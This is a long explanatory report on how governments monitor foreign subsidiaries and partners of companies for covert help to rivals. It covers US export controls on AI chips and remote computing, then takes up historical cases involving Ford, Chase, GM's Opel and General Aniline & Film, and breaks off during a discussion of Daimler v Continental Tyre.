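# How Governments Monitor AI Companies' Foreign Subsidiaries and Partners for Covert Help to Rivals

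## How a foreign affiliate can help a rival, and how governments find out

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the advanced chips that developers need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the most relevant rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

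A government can enforce such rules fairly easily against a company on its own soil, but a large company is usually a group of companies. A firm in California may own a subsidiary in Singapore, a separate legal entity with its own directors, contracts and customers. It may also pay a contractor in Taiwan to make its chips and a partner in Malaysia to house its servers. Any of these companies may be free to do business that the law forbids the Californian firm to do. Similarly, a Chinese company that cannot import a chip into Shanghai can open a subsidiary in a country where the chip is on sale. Companies are affiliates if one owns the other or they share an owner, and the company at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent.

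### Four channels

Hardware is the most obvious kind of help. Say a Chinese AI developer sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary orders two hundred servers containing American chips for its parent's use. Since November 2023, American law has required the seller to get a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS had to repeat this in guidance in May 2026. Some sellers may have mistaken the agency's decision not to enforce a different rule for a general relaxation, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). A chip designer can also hire a foreign factory to make advanced chips and then pass them on. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore gave contract chipmakers and packaging firms extra duties to check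 their customers.

The developer can also rent servers that stay abroad. For example, a Malaysian company can buy chips, keep them in Malaysia, and sell computing time over the internet to a customer in Beijing. This was a large business. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave some estimates on the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025. He said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also put Malaysia's recent additions at around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

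Employees can carry know-how to a rival. An engineer from an American AI company's foreign subsidiary might spend a month at a rival's laboratory, showing its staff how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips. BIS restricts some of what "US persons" may do for foreign chip plants, and Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS tried to do so without stopping Americans from working for companies based in allied countries. Know-how can also reach a rival through a routine support contract. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, settled with BIS for $2 million in October 2026 over 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) recounts how the Japanese unit of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, bought the software through a Japanese distributor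 and then got updates and technical help by subscription. The software was an ordinary commercial product, but Lambda needed a licence because of who the customer was.

The last channel is access to models. A cloud company in Thailand could train a model for a Chinese firm and hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, or it could keep the weights and sell the model's answers. Either way, the customer benefits from the chips without buying or renting any. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of some advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS never enforced the scheme, and in November 2026 it deleted the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. It now controls the computing power used instead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements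 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence where a data centre uses a large volume of American-controlled computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies. The requirement does not cover models trained on small clusters or on chips outside American control.

### Lawful business, gaps and concealed violations

Much of what a foreign affiliate does with customers in a rival state is legal. For example, BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempts one use of rented advanced chips, the "commercial recommender systems" that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

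Other business exploits a gap in the law, against the government's wishes. Renting chips is the best example, and it shows how hard it can be to tell what the law allows. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could rent them. The industry had good reason to think so, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In May 2025 BIS declared that training models for Chinese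 companies was a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, but according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), this was still not a general ban.

Then in November 2026 BIS said that the 2023 rule had always covered rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". Either companies openly broke the rule for three years without BIS charging the rentals as violations, or they used a gap in it. BIS's reading seems hard to reconcile with its own earlier advice, though no court appears to have settled the question.

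A concealed violation combines a breach of the law with a deception that hides it. The deception can concern who owns the buyer, who will use the goods, or where the goods are. Hiding ownership, typically behind nominees, holding companies or a neutral nationality, is known as cloaking. Many violations involve no deception. In the Lambda case, the distributors' paperwork identified the ultimate customer, and Lambda had no written compliance procedures and no one responsible for applying them.

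To close a gap, a government needs to notice an open practice and change the rule, but to punish a concealed violation it generally needs evidence of what the people involved knew. The EAR make knowledge somewhat easier to prove because they define it to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

### Why a state can claim authority over a company abroad

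A state can base a claim over a foreign company on four kinds of link, and when a case spans several countries, these links often give different governments a claim.

Place of incorporation is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction over a company. A company formed in Singapore is subject to Singapore's courts, and Singaporean officials can demand its books or fine it. This is of limited use to Washington because Singapore might not forbid what the United States forbids.

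A government can use the owners' nationality to control a parent company and, through it, a foreign subsidiary, but its reach is limited under American sanctions law. US persons must obey sanctions anywhere in the world, but according to Friling Law's *OFAC, BIS, Or ITAR* (2026), only specified programmes apply directly to foreign subsidiaries. A ban can therefore bind an American parent but not its foreign subsidiary. BIS also uses ownership to classify foreign buyers, and treats a Singaporean buyer as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

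Control means the power to direct a company, which may not match the shareholdings. An investor with 30 percent of the shares might appoint most of the board, and a lender or dominant customer with no shares might decide what the company does. Investigators can often look up shareholdings in public registers, but proving control takes contracts, messages and testimony. Under BIS's 2026 rule, data centres must check whether persons in China and other arms-embargoed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. The licence requirement, however, depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it might not apply to a company run from Dubai and controlled by one Chinese investor, even though the check covers that control.

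A government can claim authority over goods because of their origin, regardless of which company handles them. Friling Law's *Semiconductor Export Controls In 2026* (2026) explains that the EAR cover many US-origin items after they have gone abroad, as well as some items made in foreign factories. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners and managers may therefore need Washington's permission to resell a chip to its neighbour. AI controls rely mostly on this kind of authority, because advanced chips nearly always involve American technology. It does not reach a company that handles nothing American, and it does little to control an engineer's general experience, for which the government has to rely on the engineer's nationality.

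### Following one server

Suppose the operator of a data centre near Kuala Lumpur orders a server containing an AI chip that has never been in the United States. An American company designed the chip, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan made it, and a Taiwanese assembler built it into the server.

The foreign direct product rule brings advanced chips made abroad under American law. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, so their chips are covered. Some versions of the rule apply only to goods bound for certain countries, but the version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept it that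 way in 2026.

Whether a seller needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the use, according to Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security (BIS) Licenses Under The Export Administration Regulations*. The server is powerful enough to be on the control list, and its destination is Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for Malaysia and four other countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because of the risk of diversion, meaning that goods go to a user or use other than the declared one. If the operator or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, the sale could go ahead without that licence, subject to reports that Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly.

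Next the seller checks the parties against the Entity List. BIS says it lists a foreign company when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and BIS needs no trial. The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, and the usual exceptions are unavailable unless the company's entry allows them. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications.

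Many entries carry a presumption of denial, meaning officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 More Entities* describes a typical batch of eleven companies in China and one each in Burma and Pakistan, for which BIS applied the presumption to every item subject to the EAR. Selling those companies even an ordinary office computer requires a licence if the computer is subject to the EAR. BIS reported granting only 16 new licences to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Without the number of applications, that figure is weak evidence of the refusal rate, since many sellers presumably never apply.

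The list applies to companies by name, so it doesn't automatically cover a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. BIS wrote a rule to cover companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

If our seller does need a licence, it applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Defense, Energy and State departments. A licence typically specifies the items, quantities, approved users and middlemen, and how long it is valid. It may also add conditions such as regular reports.

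The legal duties continue after the server arrives in Malaysia. The operator may need a further licence to sell it to another company. Since November 2026 it also needs one if it starts renting more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even if it had no such plan when it bought the server. But by this stage the American government is relying on a foreign company to ask permission for something American officials cannot see.

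### Sources of detection

Investigators usually ask for company records first. When the US government suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, of diverting chips, the Commerce Department sought sales records from the chip designer Nvidia in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Records can tie particular goods to a buyer, a date and a price. They are least useful when someone has lied about the customer, because the seller's files then list the false one. BIS has tried to discourage data centres from withholding customer information. Katten writes that if a data centre will not give its supplier this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

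Customs data are useful for finding unusual patterns. National Law Review describes Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming top importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, which strongly suggests that some of the demand came from elsewhere. But the data can't show whether the cause was smuggling, renting or genuine growth in local demand. Renting out computing on chips that are already installed leaves no customs record.

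In an end-use check, an official visits the company either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have arrived. The official can confirm that the buyer exists, that the server is in its rack and that the paperwork matches. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, the American embassy, or in some countries the host government, first sends a letter that identifies the transactions in question. The company therefore knows in advance what the official wants to see. A one-day visit also reveals little about who uses the server over the network on other days.

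BIS completed only 1,840 of these visits in fiscal year 2025, across 73 countries, and 1,786 of them came after shipment. Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's internal auditor, found that such follow-up visits covered less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, covered in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, a lawmaker said there were eleven American export control officers abroad. BIS credits these officers with about 88 percent of the checks, so if both figures hold, each averaged nearly 150 that year.

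In a product teardown, engineers open a device from the rival state, examine the chips inside and work out who made them. This can provide stronger evidence than any paperwork, and can be close to conclusive, that a forbidden part got through. A teardown alone cannot show who sent the part, when, or whether the maker knew. It also does not help with rented computing, where there is no device to open.

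Informants and intercepts are the main sources of evidence about intent. An employee may know that the named customer is a front, and an intercepted message may contain the instruction to hide it. But informants can have grudges or see only part of a deal, and intelligence agencies are often reluctant to reveal intercepts in court or to an ally. Even good intelligence may not settle the question. In the Megaspeed affair, CNN reported that the government held intercepts but that officials disagreed over evidence that a company executive had links to Chinese intelligence.

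Partner governments can enter premises and compel answers where American officials cannot. They can also collect information that no exporter has. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use roughly indicates how many chips are running, but not whose work they are doing. However, a partner government may have no law against the conduct, or may want the investment. Since October 2022, when a host government obstructs a BIS visit to a company, BIS has been able to place that company on its Unverified List, which removes licence exceptions. If the obstruction lasts another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

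## Ford, Chase and other American firms in occupied Europe, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, American companies owned factories and offices in Germany and the countries it occupied, where American officials could not inspect them. At the start of the war, about 250 American firms had more than $450 million of assets in Germany, according to Ford Motor Company's *Research Findings About Ford-Werke Under the Nazi Regime* (2001). Ford published the study after a BBC inquiry and a lawsuit over forced labour at its German subsidiary, Ford-Werke. The subsidiary built between 87,000 and 92,000 vehicles during the war, mostly for the German army.

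American investigators wanted to know whether the parent companies were still helping their businesses in occupied Europe. They learned a good deal about Ford, but most of it too late to change anything, and they had little legal basis for charging anyone.

### What American law covered

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 made it a crime for anyone in the United States to trade with an enemy without a licence, directly or through someone else. The ban applied only if the trader knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the other party was an enemy. The Act defined enemies largely by where they were. Once the United States and Germany were at war, companies incorporated in Germany and foreign companies that did business there were enemies, regardless of who owned their shares.

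Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941. From that day Ford-Werke was legally an enemy of the United States, even though Ford, in Dearborn, Michigan, held most of its shares. Ford could no longer send it parts or money without a licence. But the Trading with the Enemy Act imposed no duties on Ford-Werke itself, so its managers in Cologne committed no offence under the Act by making trucks for the German army.

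President Roosevelt issued the first freezing order on 10 April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway and well before the United States entered the war. He extended the orders as the war spread. To keep Germany from getting hold of assets in America that belonged to the people it had conquered, the orders barred anyone from moving the property of an occupied country, or of its citizens and companies, without a licence from Foreign Funds Control, an office of the US Treasury. Ford's French subsidiary needed a licence to move money through a New York bank, but it needed no permission from Washington to build trucks from French steel and sell them to the German army for francs. Its American owners were also free to write to it until December 1941.

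On 13 December 1941 Roosevelt issued a general licence that joined the 1917 Act to the freezing orders, so that a company needed only the Treasury's permission to deal with the enemy. On 18 December Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which authorised the censorship of mail and cables leaving the country and widened the president's power over foreign-owned property. The government could now take over a German-owned business in America, such as the chemical company General Aniline and Film. It could not do the same to an American-owned business in Germany, because it had no one there to carry out a takeover.

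With Germany holding most of Europe, the Treasury then had to define who counted as an enemy. It did so in General Ruling No. 11 of 18 March 1942, reprinted in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 2399* (1942). The ruling banned unlicensed trade or communication with any "enemy national", a term that covered any company "to the extent that it is actually situated within enemy territory". Enemy territory meant Germany, Italy, Japan and the land they controlled. Communication meant any letter, cable or telephone message, sent directly or indirectly. The ruling also covered everyone on the Proclaimed List, a published blacklist of people and firms thought to be working with the Axis powers. Treasury officials explained that under the 1917 wording an American exporter often could not tell whether a firm in Latin America was also doing business in Germany. The exporter could now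 check whether the firm was on the list.

Under the ruling, an American-owned factory in occupied territory was an enemy national like any other. Its parent company needed authorisation from the Office of Censorship to write to it, and a Treasury licence too if the letter was part of a business transaction. In France, only the north, which Germany had occupied in 1940, counted as enemy territory. Germany had left the south to a French government at Vichy, with which the United States kept up diplomatic relations. Ford's main French factory was at Poissy, near Paris, in the occupied part.

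The Treasury came closest to giving orders to foreign subsidiaries twelve days later, in Public Circular No. 18. According to the text in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 2405* (1942), no person subject to American jurisdiction could do business with an enemy national, and "person" included any company that Americans owned or controlled. A Ford company incorporated in Argentina was therefore bound even if all its managers were Argentine. The penalties included blacklisting, frozen assets and prosecution. However, the ban applied only to persons "within the Western Hemisphere". The Treasury's press release referred to subsidiaries "wheresoever located", but it was explaining a rule for American concerns in Latin America, and the circular's own ban has the geographical limit. The ban therefore did not cover Ford of France, and blacklisting would have done little to deter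 its manager because the company's only large customer was the German army.

American law restricted what Ford could do in Dearborn but did not restrict Ford of France. A prosecution therefore had to be based on something that Ford's Dearborn office had sent, written or received.

### The letters between Dearborn and Paris

Maurice Dollfus ran Ford of France. He was friendly with Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son and the president of the American company, and had stayed at his house in Florida in March 1939. After France fell in June 1940, the German authorities put Robert Schmidt, a manager of Ford-Werke, in charge of Ford's plants in Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Dollfus persuaded German officials in Paris to let him run the French plants. Schmidt gave up his French post in January 1941 and later blamed the "passive resistance" of the French managers.

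Dollfus reported openly what he was making and for whom. On 18 July 1940 he told Edsel Ford that he had delivered trucks, cars and many spare parts to the German authorities. Charles Sorensen, a senior Ford executive, replied that management in Dearborn was pleased that the company could still do business. On 31 August Dollfus wrote that his entire production had gone to the Germans, and that the Fords' attitude of "strict neutrality" had been an invaluable protection for their companies in Europe. All of this was lawful, because the United States was neutral and no order barred Americans from receiving such letters or approving of what they reported.

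The letters continued after the United States entered the war. The State Department passed them between the two companies through the American embassy at Vichy. Ford Motor Company's researchers found 13 messages from Ford of France to its parent between January and October 1942, and five in the other direction. In March 1942 the embassy told Washington, in a dispatch for Edsel Ford, that British aircraft had bombed the Poissy plant, which was making trucks for the German army. In June Dollfus reported that he had dispersed his machinery around the country, and that the French government had promised to pay for the damage.

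Edsel Ford replied on 17 July 1942 that he was glad the organisation was in good health and Dollfus was carrying on as well as he could in the circumstances. He wrote that he had shown the letter to his father and Sorensen, and that all three hoped Dollfus would "continue to carry on the good work that you are doing".

This was four months after General Ruling No. 11, which covered letters sent indirectly as well as directly. Because Dollfus's factory was in the occupied zone, it would have been a weak defence to argue that the letter was handed over in Vichy, in unoccupied France. A better defence would have been that the government had carried the letter. The State Department did not issue licences, but a jury seems unlikely to have convicted a man for a letter that his own government had delivered.

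### The Treasury's case and why it failed

The investigation began after the American consulate in Algiers reported in July 1942 that Ford-Afrique, a subsidiary of Ford of France, had moved its head office from France to Algeria with the approval of the authorities in occupied France. It looked odd that the Germans would let an American-owned company do this. Treasury investigators went to Dearborn to find out how much control Ford had over the French business, and examined files including the personal files of Edsel Ford and Sorensen.

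J. John Lawler wrote up the results for the Treasury around 1943. He concluded that Dollfus had worked so well with the Germans that he had largely displaced his colleagues at Ford-Werke, and had raised production above its peacetime level. He also found "at least a tacit acceptance" by Edsel Ford, as quoted in The Nation, that the family's known neutrality was bringing favours from Germany. The Treasury's main proof of approval was the sentence about "good work".

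How well Ford of France served Germany is still disputed. British intelligence put its output in 1944 at 400 to 500 vehicles a month, and an American report of September 1945 put its highest monthly output of the war at 900. The historical article *Resistance or Collaboration?* finds that the company's managers were not trying to harm the German war effort, but finds it plausible that they produced less for Germany than they could have, especially in 1943 and 1944. If they did, Dollfus was not the willing supplier the Treasury described.

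In August 1943 the Justice Department reviewed the Treasury's report and found a good deal of "opinion, argument and conjecture" in it. The department read Edsel Ford's letter as a polite note from a superior to a loyal subordinate. Ford had died in May, so he could no longer be prosecuted. The assistant attorney general on the case concluded that the 1942 letters appeared to have violated the Trading with the Enemy Act, but he advised against criminal proceedings and thought further investigation unjustified.

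These reasons seem to apply to different charges. The vagueness of Edsel Ford's letter mattered a great deal if the charge was that he had encouraged production for the German army, but hardly at all if it was only that he had communicated with an enemy national, because the ruling banned letters of any kind. The Justice Department seems to have accepted that he had probably committed the lesser offence and decided it was not worth a trial. His death cannot be the whole explanation, because a company can be prosecuted after its president has died. The war may also have played a part, since by early 1944 Ford's Willow Run plant was the leading producer of heavy bombers for the American military, but that is only a guess, and nothing in the department's stated reasons supports it.

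### Where the evidence came from, and when

The visit to Dearborn produced the best evidence because Ford had kept the correspondence. Licence files were less useful because they covered only deals that companies had asked permission for.

Censors could read ordinary mail. From December 1941, American telegraph companies had to submit every message going abroad to a naval censor. Allied censors elsewhere did similar work, and the records of Ford-Werke's dealings with Ford agents in neutral countries include a British-Egyptian censorship report of January 1944. But censors did not need to intercept the letters between Dearborn and Paris, because one department of the American government was delivering them, even as another was about to investigate them.

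Reports from intelligence officers were quick but unreliable. According to an American report of 1943, Ford's company in Finland, which was then fighting on Germany's side, only serviced cars imported for sale there. According to a British report of June 1944, the same company was assembling 645 trucks a month in July 1942. Informants' claims could also be hard to confirm. A former Ford-Werke employee told American military officials that a manager in Cologne had been in touch with Ford by radio-telephone after 1942. The Justice Department looked into the claim and dropped it, and Ford Motor Company's researchers found no direct evidence for it either.

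American troops captured the Cologne plant on 6 March 1945. Shelling and souvenir-hunting soldiers had scattered papers around the site before investigators began work, but the US Army still had enough from captured files and interviews with Schmidt to produce a long report that September, with minutes and letters attached. Lawyers and historians still rely on the report. By September, the plant was repairing vehicles for the Allies.

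The Treasury's French inquiry was also late, though by a smaller margin. Edsel Ford's letter of 17 July 1942 is the last wartime message from Dearborn to Ford of France that the company's researchers found. Germany occupied the rest of France in November, and the U.S. embassy at Vichy closed. The Treasury's findings reached Secretary Henry Morgenthau in May 1943, six months after the occupation had cut off the correspondence.

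### Chase's Paris branch and General Motors' Opel

Chase National Bank of New York kept its Paris office open under the occupation. The office was a branch and so legally part of Chase itself, whereas Ford of France was a French company with its own board.

General Ruling No. 11 used the words "to the extent that" to treat parts of the same company separately, so Chase's Paris branch was an enemy national but its New York head office was not. The head office therefore needed permission to write to its staff in Paris. The freezing orders already treated a transfer between an American bank and its foreign branch as one between two banks, which made it subject to licensing when a blocked country was involved.

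Chase could have been easier to blame than Ford because its Paris office was a branch, and so part of the bank itself, while Ford could point to a separate company with a German custodian. But the 1917 Act applied to persons in the United States, and it is arguable whether a clerk opening an account for a German customer in Paris counted as one. To make a stronger case, investigators would have needed an instruction from New York, or proof that New York knew about the business and let it continue. Treasury officials could search Chase's New York files at any time, but they could not see the branch's own books until the Allies freed Paris in August 1944, when there was no longer any business with the occupiers to stop.

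General Motors owned all of Opel, a much bigger German carmaker than Ford-Werke. Responding to news reports of alleged collaboration in 1998, a GM spokesman said that the company had lost day-to-day control of its German plants in September 1939 and had not assisted the Nazis in any way during the war. *Ford and GM Scrutinized for Alleged Nazi Collaboration*, which includes his response, also describes American soldiers finding the enemy driving Opel trucks. According to a summary by JTA, a Jewish news agency, the documents behind the reports showed that American managers of both companies went along with converting their German plants to military production while resisting Roosevelt's calls to do the same at home.

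GM's reply is incomplete, because a company can lose day-to-day control and still know what its factory makes. The reply also leaves out the years before the war, when the conversion started and American managers had more say. If GM went along with the conversion then, it broke no American law that the Treasury enforced, since the United States was at peace with Germany until December 1941. The criticism of GM is mostly moral, and nobody asked wartime investigators to settle it.

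### What the parents knew, what they gained and what they could stop

The argument that the American parents had lost control of their subsidiaries is strongest for Ford-Werke after 1941. No American or British director attended a board meeting there after April 1938. In November 1939 the chairman, Heinrich Albert, told Ford's head office in Dearborn that new German rules limited his reports to little more than the main items of the balance sheet. The last known direct message between the two companies is dated 28 November 1941. On 15 May 1942 a Cologne court declared Ford-Werke under enemy influence and made Schmidt its custodian, answerable to a Reich commissioner for enemy property. Schmidt needed the commissioner's approval to contact the American shareholders.

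Simon Reich, a political scientist whom Ford hired as a consultant, concluded from the company's research that its Dearborn headquarters was not complicit in the German war effort. He also found no sign that headquarters knew of the forced labour at Cologne, or of the concentration camp prisoners who worked there in 1944 and 1945. The best available evidence suggests there were at most 65 of these prisoners. An analysis by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers suggested that Ford-Werke made modest profits early in the war and much larger losses in the war's last two years.

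Ford had an obvious interest in these findings, and JTA's *Ford Had No Control over Slave Labor at Its German Subsidiary* (2001) reports that Ford took the study as proof of what it had always maintained. *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (2021), a post on the scholar's blog Understanding Society, says the study's account is quite different from the critical history of forced labour at Ford and Opel by Reinhold Billstein and his co-authors. In Ford's favour, Reich's 1990 book, written before the company hired him, had already described the subsidiary as drifting away from its parent. Ford also promised to give the documents to a museum, where critics could check them. The study includes the 1942 letters and the official view that they were probably illegal, which a whitewash would have left out.

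The parent company's record is worse for the years before 1942. Ford approved the production of troop carriers for the German military in Berlin before the war, and in 1938 it shipped partly assembled trucks to Cologne that Germany later used in the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In January 1941 Edsel Ford thanked Schmidt for his "good work" in coordinating the Ford plants, which by then mostly served the German army. According to The Nation, a 1945 US Army report described German Ford as an "arsenal of Nazism" with Dearborn's consent. Ford cites an Army investigation as finding that American influence over Ford-Werke ended in December 1941. The same investigation can probably support both claims, since Dearborn could have consented while it still had influence.

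American parent companies could also have closed their French operations. *American Business and France, 1940-1941*, a conference paper, examines why some did so after the defeat while others carried on. Closing would not have kept Ford's machines from the Germans, who could have run the plant without the company, but no one in Dearborn would then have had a reason to write encouraging letters.

Ford of France falls between these cases. On 26 May 1942 the Germans replaced its board with a custodian, Albert, so Dollfus was no longer fully in charge when Edsel Ford wrote to him in July. But there is some evidence that Dearborn still had influence. Georges Lesto, Dollfus's deputy, said in 1960 that Edsel Ford had once written of "independent operations", and that the French managers had treated the phrase as "a Bible" when Schmidt tried to take over. Lesto had good reason to present his wartime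 work as resistance. If he was right, though, a parent with no legal power over the plant could still influence who ran it, which makes its silence about what the plant was producing harder to excuse.

Managers in neutral countries could refuse more easily. Schmidt tried to sell German-made parts in Spain in 1943, but the Ford dealers there turned him down because they feared the American blacklist, which would have cut off their supplies. When he visited Lisbon that June, the managers of Ford of Portugal told him that Britain and the United States met all their needs, and they reported him to the American legation as soon as he left. Ford's British company had told the Spanish business in 1940 not to trade with the enemy. In 1944 Foreign Funds Control asked Dearborn to tell its Swedish affiliate to stop importing cars from occupied Denmark, and Dearborn did.

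These companies were no more American than Ford of France. They listened because they depended on American and British goods and because no German official could give them orders. The blacklist also discouraged help to Germany before it happened, and it did not require proof of what a manager had known. In Zurich, a Ford sales office was blacklisted after it refused to break with Germany. In 1944 its manager wrote to Ford's British company asking for his unpaid salary, and the company told him it could not pay.

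## General Aniline and Film: German ownership behind a Swiss company

Unlike Ford-Werke, an American-owned company that Washington could not reach, General Aniline & Film (GAF) was an American company that the US government believed belonged to IG Farben, the dominant German chemical firm. GAF made dyes, photographic film and copying machines. Its management reported for 1941 that it was the largest US producer of dyes for military uniforms, and that over 60 percent of its dye division's output went to defence work. On paper, GAF belonged to a company in neutral Switzerland, and the American and Swiss governments argued for about twenty years over who really owned it.

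### The chain from Frankfurt to New York

IG Chemie was a Swiss holding company founded in Basel in 1928. The American company was incorporated in Delaware in 1929 as the American IG Chemical Corporation and renamed General Aniline & Film (GAF) in 1939, according to *General Aniline & Film Corporation*, an entry in Dodis, a database of Swiss diplomatic history. Its first president was Hermann Schmitz, one of the most senior men at IG Farben, and his brother Dietrich succeeded him. According to a summary by the International Court of Justice, the Swiss and US governments both accepted that IG Farben had controlled GAF through IG Chemie until 1940.

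IG Chemie claimed 455,624 of GAF's class A shares and 2,050,000 of its class B shares, together well over 90 percent of the stock. The American pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case* list the registered holders. IG Chemie held class A shares in its own name, but all the class B shares it claimed were registered in other names. Two Dutch companies held 900,000 of them, a firm called L. D. Pickering held 650,000 for one of those companies, and a Zurich bank held the remaining 500,000.

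Tracing one of these names to the owner took several steps. The share register listed certificate number 4, for 500,000 shares, under the Zurich bank's name. The certificate was in New York at the Bankers Trust Company, which had received it from a law firm in October 1941 and was holding it for H. Sturzenegger & Cie, a private bank in Basel. Only Sturzenegger's books would show who owned the shares and who gave the orders, and those books were in Switzerland, where breaking bank secrecy was a crime.

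A contract linked IG Farben in Frankfurt to IG Chemie in Basel. In February 1929 IG Farben guaranteed IG Chemie's ordinary shareholders a dividend at the same rate as its own. An IG Chemie share was therefore nearly equivalent to an IG Farben share, but IG Farben did not appear as IG Chemie's owner.

### Was IG Chemie Swiss?

IG Chemie was a real Swiss company, with its office in Basel and some shareholders who were neither German nor connected with IG Farben. It said it had broken with IG Farben in 1940. The Swiss Compensation Office, a government agency, investigated in June and July 1945 and again between November 1945 and February 1946, and both times concluded that the break was complete.

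The US government argued that the break was another disguise. In its answer to IG Chemie's later lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged a conspiracy dating back to about 1920 among IG Farben, IG Chemie, Sturzenegger's bank and others. According to the department, the conspirators had placed blocks of shares with companies and people loyal to IG Farben, and had used loans, options and patent agreements to keep control.

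The department said IG Farben wanted to avoid German and foreign taxes, hold reserves in sound currencies, escape boycotts of German goods, and keep its foreign property from being confiscated if Germany went to war. Most of these purposes had little to do with war, so the structure itself was weak evidence of hostile intent. An ordinary company avoiding taxes might have built much the same thing. The department also alleged more than it could document, and it admitted that it did not know many of the dates and details.

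Better evidence came from the new board that the government appointed after seizing GAF. The board wrote that the company's products came "almost entirely" from research done in Germany, and that Germans had decided what it made and sold. As a government appointee, the board had a reason to make the old management look bad. But it also had to build a research department from scratch, which is hard to explain if GAF had been independent. This shows that GAF depended on IG Farben before the war, but not whether IG Farben still had a claim on the shares after 1940.

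### The seizure

The US Treasury put GAF under a business licence in June 1941, so the company could operate only on the Treasury's terms. That year GAF's directors tried and failed to persuade IG Chemie to sell its stock to American investors. They removed Dietrich Schmitz as president and in October elected John E. Mack.

On 16 February 1942 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau took ownership of about 97 percent of GAF's shares. In his order he described them only as the property of nationals of a country covered by the freezing orders, which by then included Switzerland, and did not claim that they were German. The State Department told the Swiss government the same day that it considered IG Chemie a cloak for IG Farben. The shares went to a new official, the Alien Property Custodian, in April, but the Custodian did not formally find that they had been held for IG Farben until 15 February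 1943.

Government agencies had many of the company's executives, engineers and chemists dismissed or suspended, and the new board had to replace them while converting the factories to war work. The board reported record output at four of the five plants by the end of 1942. According to Time, GAF was by far the biggest of the 434 enemy companies that the government seized during the war.

### From place of incorporation to control

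Whether the government could keep the shares depended on what makes a company an enemy. A court can look at the country whose law created the company, or at the people who run it.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced this choice in Daimler v Continental Tyre in 1916. Continental Tyre was an English company that sold German tyres. Its German parent and other Germans held every share but one, which belonged to the company's secretary, a naturalised British subject. The directors lived in Germany. When Continental sued the British carmaker Daimler for a trade debt, Daimler replied that paying it would be trading with the enemy. The Court of Appeal had sided with Continental, ruling that a company formed in England was English whoever owned it.

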